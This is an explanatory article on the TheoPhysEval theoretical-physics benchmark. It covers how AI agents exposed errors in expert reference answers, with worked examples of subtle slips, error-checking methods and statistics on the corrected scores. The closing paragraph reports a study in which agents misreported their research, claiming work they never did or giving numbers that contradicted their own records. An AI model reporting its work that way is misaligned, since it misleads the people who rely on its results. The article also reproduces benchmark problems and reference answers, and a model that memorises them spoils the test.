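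Chandra and colleagues do not identify any of the corrected problems or describe any of the errors, and neither does Raju in his post. Readers therefore can't compare the original answers, the faulty steps and the corrected answers, although they can for the question about four stars in Humanity's Last Exam.

The omission stands out because the paper is quite specific about the agents' mistakes. On the isolated track of the black-string problem, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves when they needed the areas of surfaces. On a problem about the frequencies of a field in a curved spacetime, DeepSeek chose the wrong set of basic solutions on one track and Gemini made a similar error on the other. Opus made a small error when setting up a differential equation for a quantum field theory problem. Chandra and colleagues give the problem number for each of these mistakes. They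 also attach footnotes to the two prompts with unspecified conventions and to the problem whose solution another group later published, but no prompt has a footnote about a corrected solution.

They don't explain why. Courtesy is one possible reason, since many of the prompts build on recent papers and a specialist could often guess who contributed a problem. But several contributors are also authors, and an expert who made an error in good faith and then corrected it has little to be embarrassed about. A short list of the errors would have been among the most useful things in the paper.

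The organisers have put the reference answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. A physicist can use them to check whether an answer is right today, but not whether the contributor started with a different one, unless the organisers uploaded an earlier version before making the correction.

The published answers also lack full derivations. Chandra and colleagues advise readers who want a detailed solution to get one from a language model that can solve the problem, and they provide the table of marks as a guide to which models can. This advice is more useful for learning the method than for checking a correction, because a derivation from Astra is poor independent evidence that Astra was right.

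Although the affected problems aren't named, the final marks give some evidence about the corrected answers. Opus passed 48 of Astra's 49 problems on at least one of the two tracks, missing only the series for π. So each corrected reference answer, except possibly that one, agrees with answers from two models made by different companies. The models may share some weaknesses because they probably learned from much of the same physics literature, but their agreement is still stronger evidence than Astra's answer alone.

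### The problem that no agent solved

The problem about finding an equation for a curve was not among those the experts corrected in Astra's favour, because Astra's answer stayed wrong.

The prompt asks for an "autonomous differential equation", meaning one in which time does not appear explicitly. It allows at most five terms, no derivative above the first, and round coefficients between −1000 and 1000. The contributor's equation is

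$$f'(t)=D^{1/5}f(t)-5D^{1/3}f(t)+500f(t-1)+550$$

The symbols $D^{1/5}$ and $D^{1/3}$ stand for fractional derivatives. An ordinary first derivative gives the slope of a curve at one moment. A fractional derivative of order $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, depends on the curve's whole history since $t=0$:

$$D^{\alpha}f(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(1-\alpha)}\frac{d}{dt}\int_0^t\frac{f(s)}{(t-s)^{\alpha}}\,ds$$

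Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The equation also has a delay, because $f(t-1)$ is the height of the curve one unit of time earlier.

The delay makes the problem especially hard to work backwards. The displayed curve runs from $t=0$ to $t=5$, but the equation also needs values from before $t=0$, which the contributor set to −1.1. During the first unit of time, the last two terms therefore cancel exactly, since $500\times(-1.1)+550=0$. The curve starts at about 0.00001 and stays close to zero. At $t=1$ the delayed value jumps from −1.1 to almost zero, the terms stop canceling, and the slope jumps by about 550. A solver has to work out from the picture that something not shown in it caused the jump in slope.

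Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution plays on the phrase "differential equation" and might seem unfair. They defend it by saying that physicists often have imprecise data and sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions. The prompt told agents to output 0 if no such equation existed, and a solver who considered only ordinary derivatives could easily have concluded that none did.

The team discussed at least one problem with Astra in a private chat, separate from the final runs. There, Astra did guess that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients. The disputes over reference answers may have taken place in similar chats, though nobody on the team describes how they questioned the models.

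No similar argument rules out the other 49 problems. The π and wormhole prompts had unspecified conventions, but that doesn't show whether their original solutions also contained errors. A problem that all five agents passed might have had a wrong reference answer at first, and all five would then have failed it until the answer was corrected. Difficulty doesn't help identify the affected problems either, because an expert can drop a factor of two in an easy calculation as well as a hard one.

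### What the contributors saw before they rechecked

Neither account describes what the organisers sent to the contributors. The organisers had evidently read some of Astra's working, because Chandra and colleagues write that Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well as the final answer. The organisers may have sent the contributors this working, sent only the final answer, or just asked them to check again.

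A contributor who had Astra's full derivation could compare it line by line with their own and find where the two diverged. This is the fastest method and usually makes the error easy to recognise, but someone who has just read a fluent argument may accept a mistake in it. A contributor who had only Astra's number would have to find the error alone, and might stop checking once they reached that number.

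The strongest evidence would come from a contributor who redid the calculation without knowing Astra's derivation or answer and got the same result. Such a match would be stronger evidence for some problems than for others. The two-loop particle calculation requires six very precise numbers, and nobody would match all six by accident. Another problem asks only for the number of independent structures needed to describe a four-quark particle, so two people could reach the same whole number by different wrong routes. These two problems are only illustrations, and nothing suggests that either had a faulty reference answer.

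### Whether a model ever defended a wrong answer

Raju doesn't say how often a model maintained an answer that turned out to be wrong. Without that number, it's hard to judge how much weight to give a model's disagreement with a reference answer.

Suppose that a model keeps its answer with probability $r$ when it is right and with probability $w$ when it is wrong. If it keeps its answer after a challenge, the odds that it is right change as follows:

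$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{r}{w}$$

If the odds that the model is right start out even, and $r=0.9$ and $w=0.3$, its persistence raises them to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that it is right. If the model is just as persistent when it is wrong, so that $w$ is also 0.9, the odds stay even and its persistence gives the organisers no information. The contributors' recalculations don't depend on these odds, but knowing $w$ would help a physicist decide whether to spend a day rechecking a solution.

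The published results contain no direct estimate of it, but they show that models can repeat a mistake. Each track was a separate run, and on both tracks Opus made the same mistake with the π series and GLM wrongly asserted that the problem about field frequencies was equivalent to a different problem.

Astra also made confident mistakes. On the isolated track, it failed three problems that it solved on the realistic track: one on fluid flowing over a flat plate, one on an electron that loses energy by radiating, and one on whether two quantum field theories are equivalent. It rejected two of these as impossible, but its answers on the realistic track show that both had solutions. Chandra and colleagues don't say which two it rejected.

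## How a small error survives in a physics calculation and how a check finds it

Nobody has published the contributors' faulty steps, but three problems from TheoPhysEval show what a subtle error looks like and how a physicist would catch it. None of the three is known to be among the corrected cases. The error in the black-hole problem is invented, and AI agents made the errors in the other two.

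### A missing factor of two

The problem about the space close to a black hole's horizon takes only a few lines of algebra, and all five agents passed it on both tracks. In this region, spacetime is a product of two surfaces. One contains time and a single direction of space, and has radius $L$. The other is the horizon itself, for example a sphere, and has radius $R$. The radii depend on $V$, which is the energy that certain fields have even in empty space, and on $V_{\mathrm{BH}}$, which comes from the black hole's charges. For an ordinary charged black hole, the prompt gives these equations (with $L$ written here for its $R_{\mathrm{AdS}}$):

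$$V-\frac{2}{R^2}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{BH}}}{R^4}=0, \qquad -\frac{2}{L^2}=V-\frac{V_{\mathrm{BH}}}{R^4}$$

The solver has to extend them to surfaces that curve differently. The label $k$ gives the curvature of the surface that contains time, and $\tilde{k}$ gives the curvature of the horizon. An ordinary black hole has $k=-1$ and $\tilde{k}=1$. Each label multiplies its own curvature term, so the general equations are

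$$\frac{2\tilde{k}}{R^2}=V+\frac{V_{\mathrm{BH}}}{R^4}, \qquad \frac{2k}{L^2}=V-\frac{V_{\mathrm{BH}}}{R^4}$$

The prompt then asks for $L$ and $R$ when $k=3$, $\tilde{k}=2$, $V=3/4$ and $V_{\mathrm{BH}}=1$. With $x=1/R^2$, the equation for the horizon becomes

$$x^2-4x+\tfrac{3}{4}=0, \qquad x=2\pm\tfrac{\sqrt{13}}{2}$$

The smaller root, $x\approx0.197$, gives $R\approx2.252$. The other equation then gives $6/L^2=\tfrac34-x^2\approx0.711$, so $L\approx2.905$. The larger root, $x\approx3.803$, would make $L^2$ negative, so the solver discards it.

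Suppose a solver sees the 2 in $2/R^2$, remembers that $\tilde{k}$ is 2 in this problem, and writes $\tilde{k}/R^2$ where the general equation needs $2\tilde{k}/R^2$, but makes no other mistake.

| Step | Correct derivation | Derivation with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature term for the horizon | $2\tilde{k}/R^2=4x$ | $\tilde{k}/R^2=2x$ |
| Equation to solve | $x^2-4x+\frac34=0$ | $x^2-2x+\frac34=0$ |
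| Root that keeps $L^2$ positive | 0.197 | 0.5 |
| $R$ | 2.252 | $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ |
| $6/L^2$ | 0.711 | 0.5 |
| $L$ | 2.905 | $2\sqrt3\approx3.464$ |

The wrong answer looks tidier than the right one because its radii are square roots of whole numbers, whereas the correct $R^2$ is $(8+2\sqrt{13})/3$. This tidiness is an accident of the numbers in the prompt, but physicists often take a tidy result as a good sign because errors tend to spoil cancellations.

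The slip also survives several routine checks. The units are right, since both versions of the curvature term have units of one over length squared. Both radii are positive, and exactly one root is acceptable, as the solver would expect from the prompt. The final numbers also fit when substituted back into the equations they came from, because those equations already contain the slip.

A better check is to set $k=-1$ and $\tilde{k}=1$, which must reproduce the equations in the prompt. The faulty version gives $1/R^2$ where the prompt has $2/R^2$. This check takes a few seconds, and the prompt includes an explicit instruction to do it.

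The prompt also gives a third relation for the ordinary black hole, $L^2=R^2/(1-R^2V)$. Its general form is

$$L^2=\frac{kR^2}{R^2V-\tilde{k}}$$

For the correct $R$, this relation gives $L^2\approx8.438$, which matches $L\approx2.905$. For the faulty $R=\sqrt2$, it gives $L^2=-12$, while the faulty derivation found $+12$. But a solver who derives the relation from the faulty equations gets a faulty relation too, and the contradiction disappears. The check works only if the relation comes from a source independent of those equations, such as the prompt.

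Physicists also test a formula in a limiting case, a simpler situation where they already know the answer. With $V=0$, the problem reduces to a textbook charged black hole whose two radii, $L$ and $R$, are equal. The faulty equations make $L$ about 1.41 times $R$, so this test reveals the error. A test with a flat horizon, where $\tilde{k}=0$, would miss it because the term containing the error vanishes and the faulty and correct equations agree.

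A missing 2 can reflect a different convention rather than a mistake. If a physicist defines both potentials to be half as large, the 2 disappears from both equations, and the same input numbers give $R=\sqrt2$ and $L=\sqrt6$. The prompt rules out that convention by stating its equations. Dropping the 2 from only one equation isn't a convention, because no redefinition of the potentials as a pair would remove it from just one.

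Some contributors plainly expected errors of this kind. The prompt for a problem in three-dimensional quantum field theory gives a separate rule for each way that two force-carrying particles can interact with a matter particle. It says that one of these rules contains an additional factor of two and tells the solver not to add any more.

### Five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem

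The problem about the Page time of a black string involves comparing the areas of two surfaces. In this kind of theory, the entropy of the black hole's radiation is proportional to the smaller of the two areas. One surface runs through the horizon to the other side, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane and has a constant area. At first the growing surface is smaller, so the entropy rises until the Page time, when the two areas become equal.

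To find the areas, the solver needs the shape of the spacetime. Let $u$ measure the distance from the line where the two branes meet, with the horizon at $u=u_h$, and let $\mu$ be the angle around that line. In the standard description of a black string, a function $h$ describes how the horizon affects time and distance. The area of a surface at a single moment, per unit of length in any remaining directions, is then an integral over the curve $u(\mu)$:

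$$h(u)=1-\left(\frac{u}{u_h}\right)^{p}, \qquad A=\int\frac{1}{(u\sin\mu)^{p}}\sqrt{u^2+\frac{u'(\mu)^2}{h(u)}}\;d\mu$$

The number $p$ depends on the dimension of the whole spacetime. It is 3 in five dimensions, as in the 2021 paper that the problem builds on, and 2 in four, as in the problem. The temperature also depends on $p$, through $T=p/(4\pi u_h)$. Since the prompt fixes the temperature at $1/(2\pi)$, the horizon should be at $u_h=1$ in four dimensions but would be at $u_h=3/2$ in five.

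According to Chandra and colleagues, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper without adapting them to four dimensions. This mistake is hard to notice because the integrals still make sense, one area still comes to equal the other, and the computer still outputs a time. A solver might also convert the formulas only partly, changing $p$ in $h$ but not in the area, or the reverse, and that would be just as hard to notice.

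The temperature is a quick check. If a solver sets $u_h=1$ but leaves $p=3$, the black string has $T=3/(4\pi)$, which is 1.5 times the temperature in the prompt.

A more thorough test is to reproduce the published five-dimensional result. Formulas copied from the paper will reproduce its numbers, so a match alone doesn't show that they suit the new problem. The solver should therefore write the program with $p$ as an adjustable setting. To test the program as a whole, the solver should check that it matches the published values with $p=3$ and the paper's own angles before changing $p$ to 2. If a program meant for four dimensions reproduces the five-dimensional values without any change of setting, someone has forgotten to convert it.

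On the isolated track, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek measured lengths instead of areas. This is equivalent to changing the power of 2 outside the square root in the formula above to 1, because a length leaves out the surface's one remaining direction. The five-dimensional comparison would also expose this mistake, because the lengths would not match the published areas.

Published results can also be wrong. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who admitted to Kagan-Kans that he had written one of TheoPhysEval's subtly wrong answers, now sends Astra one of his old papers a day to look for missed errors. He says it comments on nearly all of them. A comment doesn't necessarily point to a real error, but a careful solver would want to compare a result against more than one published number.

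### A sign error that spread through four problems

The four problems on electronic structure are stages of one long calculation:

1. Calculate how the electrons arrange themselves in single atoms of boron and magnesium.
2. Replace each nucleus and its inner electrons, which barely take part in chemical bonding, with a smoother "pseudopotential" that acts on the outer electrons.
3. Rewrite the pseudopotentials in a form that is quicker to compute, and check for "ghost states", which are false energy levels that the rewriting can introduce.
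4. Use the results to calculate the electron energies in a crystal of magnesium diboride.

This is why GLM's early sign error on the realistic track made it fail all four problems. Chandra and colleagues don't say which sign was wrong, but the prompts show how such an error could pass some checks and fail others.

The prompt for the atoms requires a preliminary test on a hydrogen-like ion, which has a nucleus of charge $Z$ and a single electron. Its energy levels are known exactly:

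$$E_n=-\frac{Z^2}{2n^2}\ \text{hartree}$$

For $Z=5$, the charge of a boron nucleus, the lowest two levels are −12.5 and −3.125 hartree. The contributor warns that some natural ways of setting up the calculation fail this test badly, and their results can even get worse as the grid of points gets finer. The test would also catch a wrong sign in the attraction between nucleus and electron, because the electron would fly off. But the test involves only one electron, so it can't detect a wrong sign in the terms for how electrons affect one another.

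The prompt also requires a study of how the energy changes as the grid becomes finer. This measures numerical accuracy, and an equation with a wrong sign can easily pass because its solution still converges, but to the wrong energy.

Comparison with the NIST tables is a much stricter test, because the tables cover complete atoms with every term included. The smallest contribution to boron's total energy is the correlation energy, a few tenths of a hartree, which accounts for part of the way electrons avoid each other. Reversing the sign of even this term would shift the total by thousands of times the permitted difference of $10^{-4}$ hartree.

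The NIST tables list energies, so comparing against them would miss a flipped sign in the electric potentials, which the solver saves to a file and the next problem also uses. Someone could calculate the atom correctly and still flip the sign when writing the file. Checking a limiting case would catch this error. Far from a boron atom, the potential that describes repulsion by its five electrons has to approach $+5/r$, where $r$ is the distance from the nucleus, so a negative value there is wrong.

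The later checks can miss an earlier error. In the pseudopotential problem, each outer energy level has to agree with the corresponding level from the atomic calculation to within $10^{-8}$ hartree. But the solver also did the atomic calculation, so if that calculation was wrong, a correctly built pseudopotential will reproduce the wrong levels and still pass the check.

The NIST comparison earned no marks, so an agent could skip it, or notice a mismatch and carry on. GLM solved all four problems on the isolated track, where it couldn't open the NIST web pages, so the comparison wasn't necessary for getting the right answer. It was still useful as a warning on the run that went wrong.

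### Looking for the line where two derivations part

When a contributor and an agent disagree, the cleanest first step is for someone to rederive the result without seeing either answer, because an expected answer can mislead both people and the AI checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested.

The new derivation should use a different method where possible. If the contributor adapted old code, a checker who adapts the same code will repeat its errors. Starting from the basic equations takes longer but avoids any errors in the old code.

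A second numerical method can check the part of the work that a computer does. For the Page time, the contributor used a shooting routine, which works from guessed starting values. Another program could begin with a complete trial curve and adjust all of it until its area stops changing. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a numerical problem, perhaps near the end points, where the equations are hard to solve numerically. If they agree, the equations may still be wrong, because both programs use the same ones. According to the prompt for the magnesium diboride crystal, its reference values come from an independent calculation. The less that calculation shares with the original, the more protection it offers.

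Intermediate results that are easy to compute can narrow the search for an error. One problem concerns a cluster of 18 quantum spins, each of which can point up or down, and the prompt asks how many arrangements have as many spins up as down. The answer is the number of ways to choose 9 spins out of 18, or 48,620. If the agent's program gives a different number, there is no point in checking its energies yet. If the number is right, the set of arrangements is probably correct, and the checker can move on to the forces between the spins.

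Once two complete derivations exist, the checker can compare them at matching points. In the black-hole example, all six rows of the table differ, but only the curvature term contains a mistake. The later steps follow correctly from that term, so someone who started from the final radii could spend hours checking algebra that has no mistake in it. With longer derivations, it helps to start in the middle. If the halfway results agree, the first difference probably comes later, and if they don't, it is there or earlier. With 64 matching points, six comparisons are enough to find the first difference.

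Comparing two solutions is harder when the solvers used different methods, because their lines don't correspond. The solvers can still compare physical quantities that both methods have to produce, such as the area of a particular surface at a particular time. They have to translate between conventions first, or they may argue about a factor of two that comes only from different definitions.

Agreement between solvers is evidence for an answer, especially if they worked independently, but it can't settle a dispute. On the isolated track, three of the five agents calculated lengths in the Page time problem. If they made no other mistakes, they reached the same wrong number and would have outvoted Astra and Opus by three to two. The marks published by Chandra and colleagues show that, on the realistic track, ten problems had a correct answer from only one or two of the five agents, so a majority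 vote could not have chosen the right answer to any of them.

Anyone with the relevant training can check whether a line is wrong without trusting the person or model that flagged it. For example, they can use the equation in the prompt to determine whether $\tilde{k}/R^2$ should be $2\tilde{k}/R^2$, and the number of solvers who wrote $\tilde{k}/R^2$ doesn't affect the answer. A contributor who would need a day to redo a whole calculation may need only minutes to check one disputed step.

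Kagan-Kans, who interviewed Raju, reports that the organisers gave Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and that Astra identified subtle errors in those solutions. If the account is accurate, the contributors had specific objections to examine, which is far more useful than being told only that their answers were wrong.

Finding a bad line in one derivation doesn't prove the other is right, since both may contain errors. The contributor still has to correct the line and redo every step that depends on it. In the black-hole example, restoring the missing 2 changes $R$ from 1.414 to 2.252 and $L$ from 3.464 to 2.905. These match the values in the other derivation, so that one slip explains the entire disagreement. If the corrected values had still differed, at least one more mistake would remain.

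## The corrected scores and how far they can be trusted

Chandra and colleagues report these final scores out of 50. The last column gives the cost of the whole realistic run at list prices.

| Agent | Realistic track | Isolated track | Cost, realistic track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) | $116 |
| Opus | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) | $240 |
| Gemini | 34 (68%) | 31 (62%) | $95 |
| DeepSeek | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) | $37 |
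| GLM | 21 (42%) | 26 (52%) | $312 |

GLM's cost is notional, because the team used a subscription that covered both tracks for $180.

No agent on either track solved any of the problems that Astra failed on the realistic track. Most totals changed little without web search, but the set of problems solved could still change. Opus scored 46 on both tracks, yet it solved two problems only with web search and two others only without it. Astra's marks differed between the tracks on three problems, Gemini's on seven, DeepSeek's on ten and GLM's on seventeen.

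### The one answer that stayed wrong

Astra's remaining failure was the problem about finding an equation for a curve, which no agent solved on either track. The organisers would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve, so a mistake in the contributor's working can't explain this. In most of the set's problems, the solver starts from a physical setup and works out its consequences, but in this "inverse" problem the solver sees the result and has to find an equation that produces it. The contributor only had to choose an equation and plot it, which is much easier.

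Astra also spent only 42 cents on the problem on the realistic track, less than on any of the other 49, while Opus spent $16.72. Astra probably stopped early. Something similar may have happened on the isolated track with a question about whether two field theories are equivalent. Astra spent 51 cents on that attempt and failed, but it solved the question on the realistic track, where it spent $3.09.

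Without the curve problem, Astra would have scored 49 out of 49. A test-maker could also lower the scores by writing more problems like it. Chandra and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted problems that physicists encounter.

### How much 50 problems can tell

A score on 50 problems is only an estimate of how an agent would do on others of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the score reasonably well. For a score of $\hat p$ on $n$ problems, a standard version called the Wilson interval is

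$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

The simplest textbook formula works badly near 100%. For 49 out of 50 it gives an upper limit of 102%.

| Score | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (Astra's likely first score) | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| 46 (Opus, final) | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 49 (Astra, final) | 98% | 90% to 99.6% |

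The overlap between the intervals for 44 and 49 is no reason to doubt the corrections, because both scores come from the same set of problems, not two different sets. The intervals do show that an agent that fails almost one in ten problems like these could still have scored 49.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes 50 unrelated problems drawn at random. The organisers invited people they knew, and some of the problems are related. Four are stages of one electronic-structure calculation, three concern the same "maple-leaf" lattice, and three are versions of one question about field theories, with 12, 13 and 14 nodes. An agent that can solve one problem in a related group will often solve the others.

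On the isolated track, Astra solved the versions with 13 and 14 nodes but failed the one with 12. This may be random variation between runs, which a single run can't reveal. Ten more runs of Astra on the realistic track would cost under $1,200 and would show which of its 49 answers it gets every time.

The evidence that Astra is better than Opus is weaker still. On the realistic track, Astra solved three problems that Opus failed, and Opus solved none that Astra failed. If the two were equally good, three differences would all favour the same agent one time in four. This three-problem gap is smaller than the five or six marks that Astra probably gained after the first marking. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, where the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less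 than the errors in its tests.

Hu also points out that pass/fail marking can't show how far an agent has surpassed its human reference. In ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the top ten agents tie when graded against the median human, although nearly half of the runs beat that human. The problem was worse in TheoPhysEval, where Astra at first scored 0 when it did better than the reference solution.

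### Nobody mentions rechecking the matches

The published accounts describe rechecks only of reference answers that a model disputed. Rechecking an answer that Astra disputed can raise Astra's score or leave it unchanged. The score would fall only if someone found an error in a reference answer that Astra had matched, and neither Raju nor the paper mentions a search for such errors.

The number of hidden errors depends on how often Astra makes the same mistake as the contributor. Suppose that this happens with probability $q$ whenever a contributor is wrong, and that Astra otherwise gets the right answer. If the recheck caught $c$ errors, the expected number still hidden is

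$$h=\frac{cq}{1-q}$$

For $c=5$, this gives:

| Chance that Astra repeats the contributor's mistake | Expected hidden errors | Astra's score without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 48.4 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 47.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 44 |

So the hidden errors would cancel the whole gain only if Astra repeated contributors' mistakes about half the time. That rate seems far too high for a contributor's own slips, such as a dropped factor of two, but it is more plausible for errors in a published formula that both Astra and the contributor used.

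Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, because most scores barely changed when the agents lost web access. One problem builds on a 2016 paper about objects that resemble black holes but have no horizon. A human would have to open that paper just to understand the notation, yet Astra and Opus both solved the problem offline. A model that has memorised a paper this well may also have memorised its mistakes. Some contributors used AI tools, which could also lead a reference solution and an agent to share an error.

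Specialists could look for hidden errors by reworking a random sample of the matches, but a small sample would leave much uncertainty. Suppose Astra matched 44 answers at first and specialists reworked ten of them without finding an error. At the 95% confidence level, there could still be as many as ten errors among the 44. Reworking 22 without finding an error would reduce that to four, but would take roughly a working month spread over many specialties.

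### Rechecking with Astra's answer in view

According to Kagan-Kans, Astra pointed to specific errors in the human solutions, so the contributors probably knew Astra's answer when they rechecked their work. Someone who knows the answer in advance can keep adjusting a calculation until the result matches.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could produce a false match. Suppose a contributor makes a mistaken change, and the new answer is equally likely to land anywhere within a factor of ten of Astra's number, on a logarithmic scale. If the program accepts anything within 1%, about one such change in 230 would match. A contributor who tried 20 different changes, such as adding a factor of two or flipping a sign, would have about an 8% chance of finding a match. The chance of this happening on five corrected problems is about 1 in 250,000, and it is lower still where the answer has several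 numbers or a tighter error limit. False matches could therefore conceivably explain one of the corrections, but they can't plausibly explain all of them.

The contributors justified the changes by saying they had found errors in their own working, and a sign error in a particular line is an error whatever the final answer is.

The people involved had little obvious reason to favour Astra. Andreas Karch, who admitted that one of the wrong answers was his, has a free high-tier ChatGPT subscription from OpenAI, but that is a weak motive for admitting a mistake in public. Praneeth Netrapalli, one of the two coordinators, works at Google DeepMind, whose agent finished 15 problems behind Astra on the realistic track.

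### Where Opus and Astra agree

Opus's answers are a partial check on the reference answers, including those that nobody is known to have revisited. Across the two tracks, Opus matched every reference answer except those for the curve problem and the π series. Apart from the curve problem, each of its failures on the realistic track has a known cause, and none looks like a case where Opus was right and the reference answer was wrong.

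At least one of Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM also matched 41 of Astra's 49 answers on one track or the other. If one of those 41 reference answers is wrong, then the contributor and models from at least three companies all reached the same wrong result. Seven more answers have only Astra and Opus behind them:

- the problem about particles swirling around two vortices
- two of the three lattice problems
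- the quantum field theory problem on which Opus hit its output limit
- the Page time of the black string
- an entropy calculation in a modified theory of gravity
- the Euclidean wormholes

Only Astra matched the reference answer for the π series, and the organisers had widened the marking key for that problem after the runs.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than an expert finding an error in the working, because models can share a misconception, as three did on the Page time problem. But Opus reached the same answers as Astra in its own runs, which makes it less likely that the contributors simply gave in to a persuasive argument from Astra.

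A sceptic could also apply stricter rules to Astra's 49 answers. Each row below applies one rule by itself.

| Astra gets credit only if... | Score |
|---|---|
| its answer passed under the published rules | 49 (98%) |
| Opus also matched the reference answer on at least one track | 48 (96%) |
| the organisers did not widen the key for that problem | 47 (94%) |
| Astra also solved the problem without web search | 46 (92%) |
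| its answer passed at the first marking | about 44 (88%) |

The last rule is too strict, because it penalises Astra for errors that the contributors have acknowledged making. Under the other rules, Astra scores between 92% and 98%.

### A rough score for the experts

The corrections also provide an estimate of how well the contributors did on their own problems. Between three and six of their reference solutions probably contained errors, so their first answers were right on 44 to 47 of the 50 problems, or 88% to 94%. This may overstate their ability, because any mistakes that Astra shared would still be hidden and because they had picked problems they thought they could solve.

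Contributors made five errors and Astra made one, but the difference could be luck. If both were equally reliable, six errors on different problems would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time.

In their introduction, Chandra and colleagues write that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. In their discussion, they write more cautiously that the models now match world experts, and this second claim fits these numbers better. A firmer comparison would require specialists to attempt each other's problems under the same conditions as the agents.

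### How people read the result

Tabarrok's view that the AI was testing the experts overstates Astra's role in the marking, but it fairly describes how the errors were found.

Raju told Kagan-Kans that he slept badly for a couple of nights after learning the result, from a mix of astonishment, excitement and fear. He does not plan a second version, because he thinks the test has roughly reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do. A harder version would also be difficult to grade, because someone has to know the right answers and experts would probably make more mistakes on harder problems.

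Other physicists report similar experiences. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's leading theorists, told Kagan-Kans that many colleagues find AI helpful with calculations that used to be "maybe too long". A Turkish physicist posted in October that Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that human experts still have to set the direction of research. A physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation before there is anything like a TheoPhysEval problem to solve. In the team's experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, agents concentrate on details that a human might find dull. The team acknowledges that it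 can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The summary of *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* ("Physicists race against AI to solve the mysteries of the universe"), in the Brazilian newspaper Estadão, reports both the 49 correct answers and researchers' view that machines lack "taste" in questions.

Sous had made a similar argument a month before TheoPhysEval came out, writing that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. One of his examples is Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher's work on phase transitions in three dimensions. They solved the problem in $4-\varepsilon$ dimensions, where it is easier, and then set $\varepsilon=1$. Several TheoPhysEval problems also involve a change of dimension, but the contributor had already chosen the new dimension and the agent only had to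 do the calculation.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gives agents more of the research to do. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.
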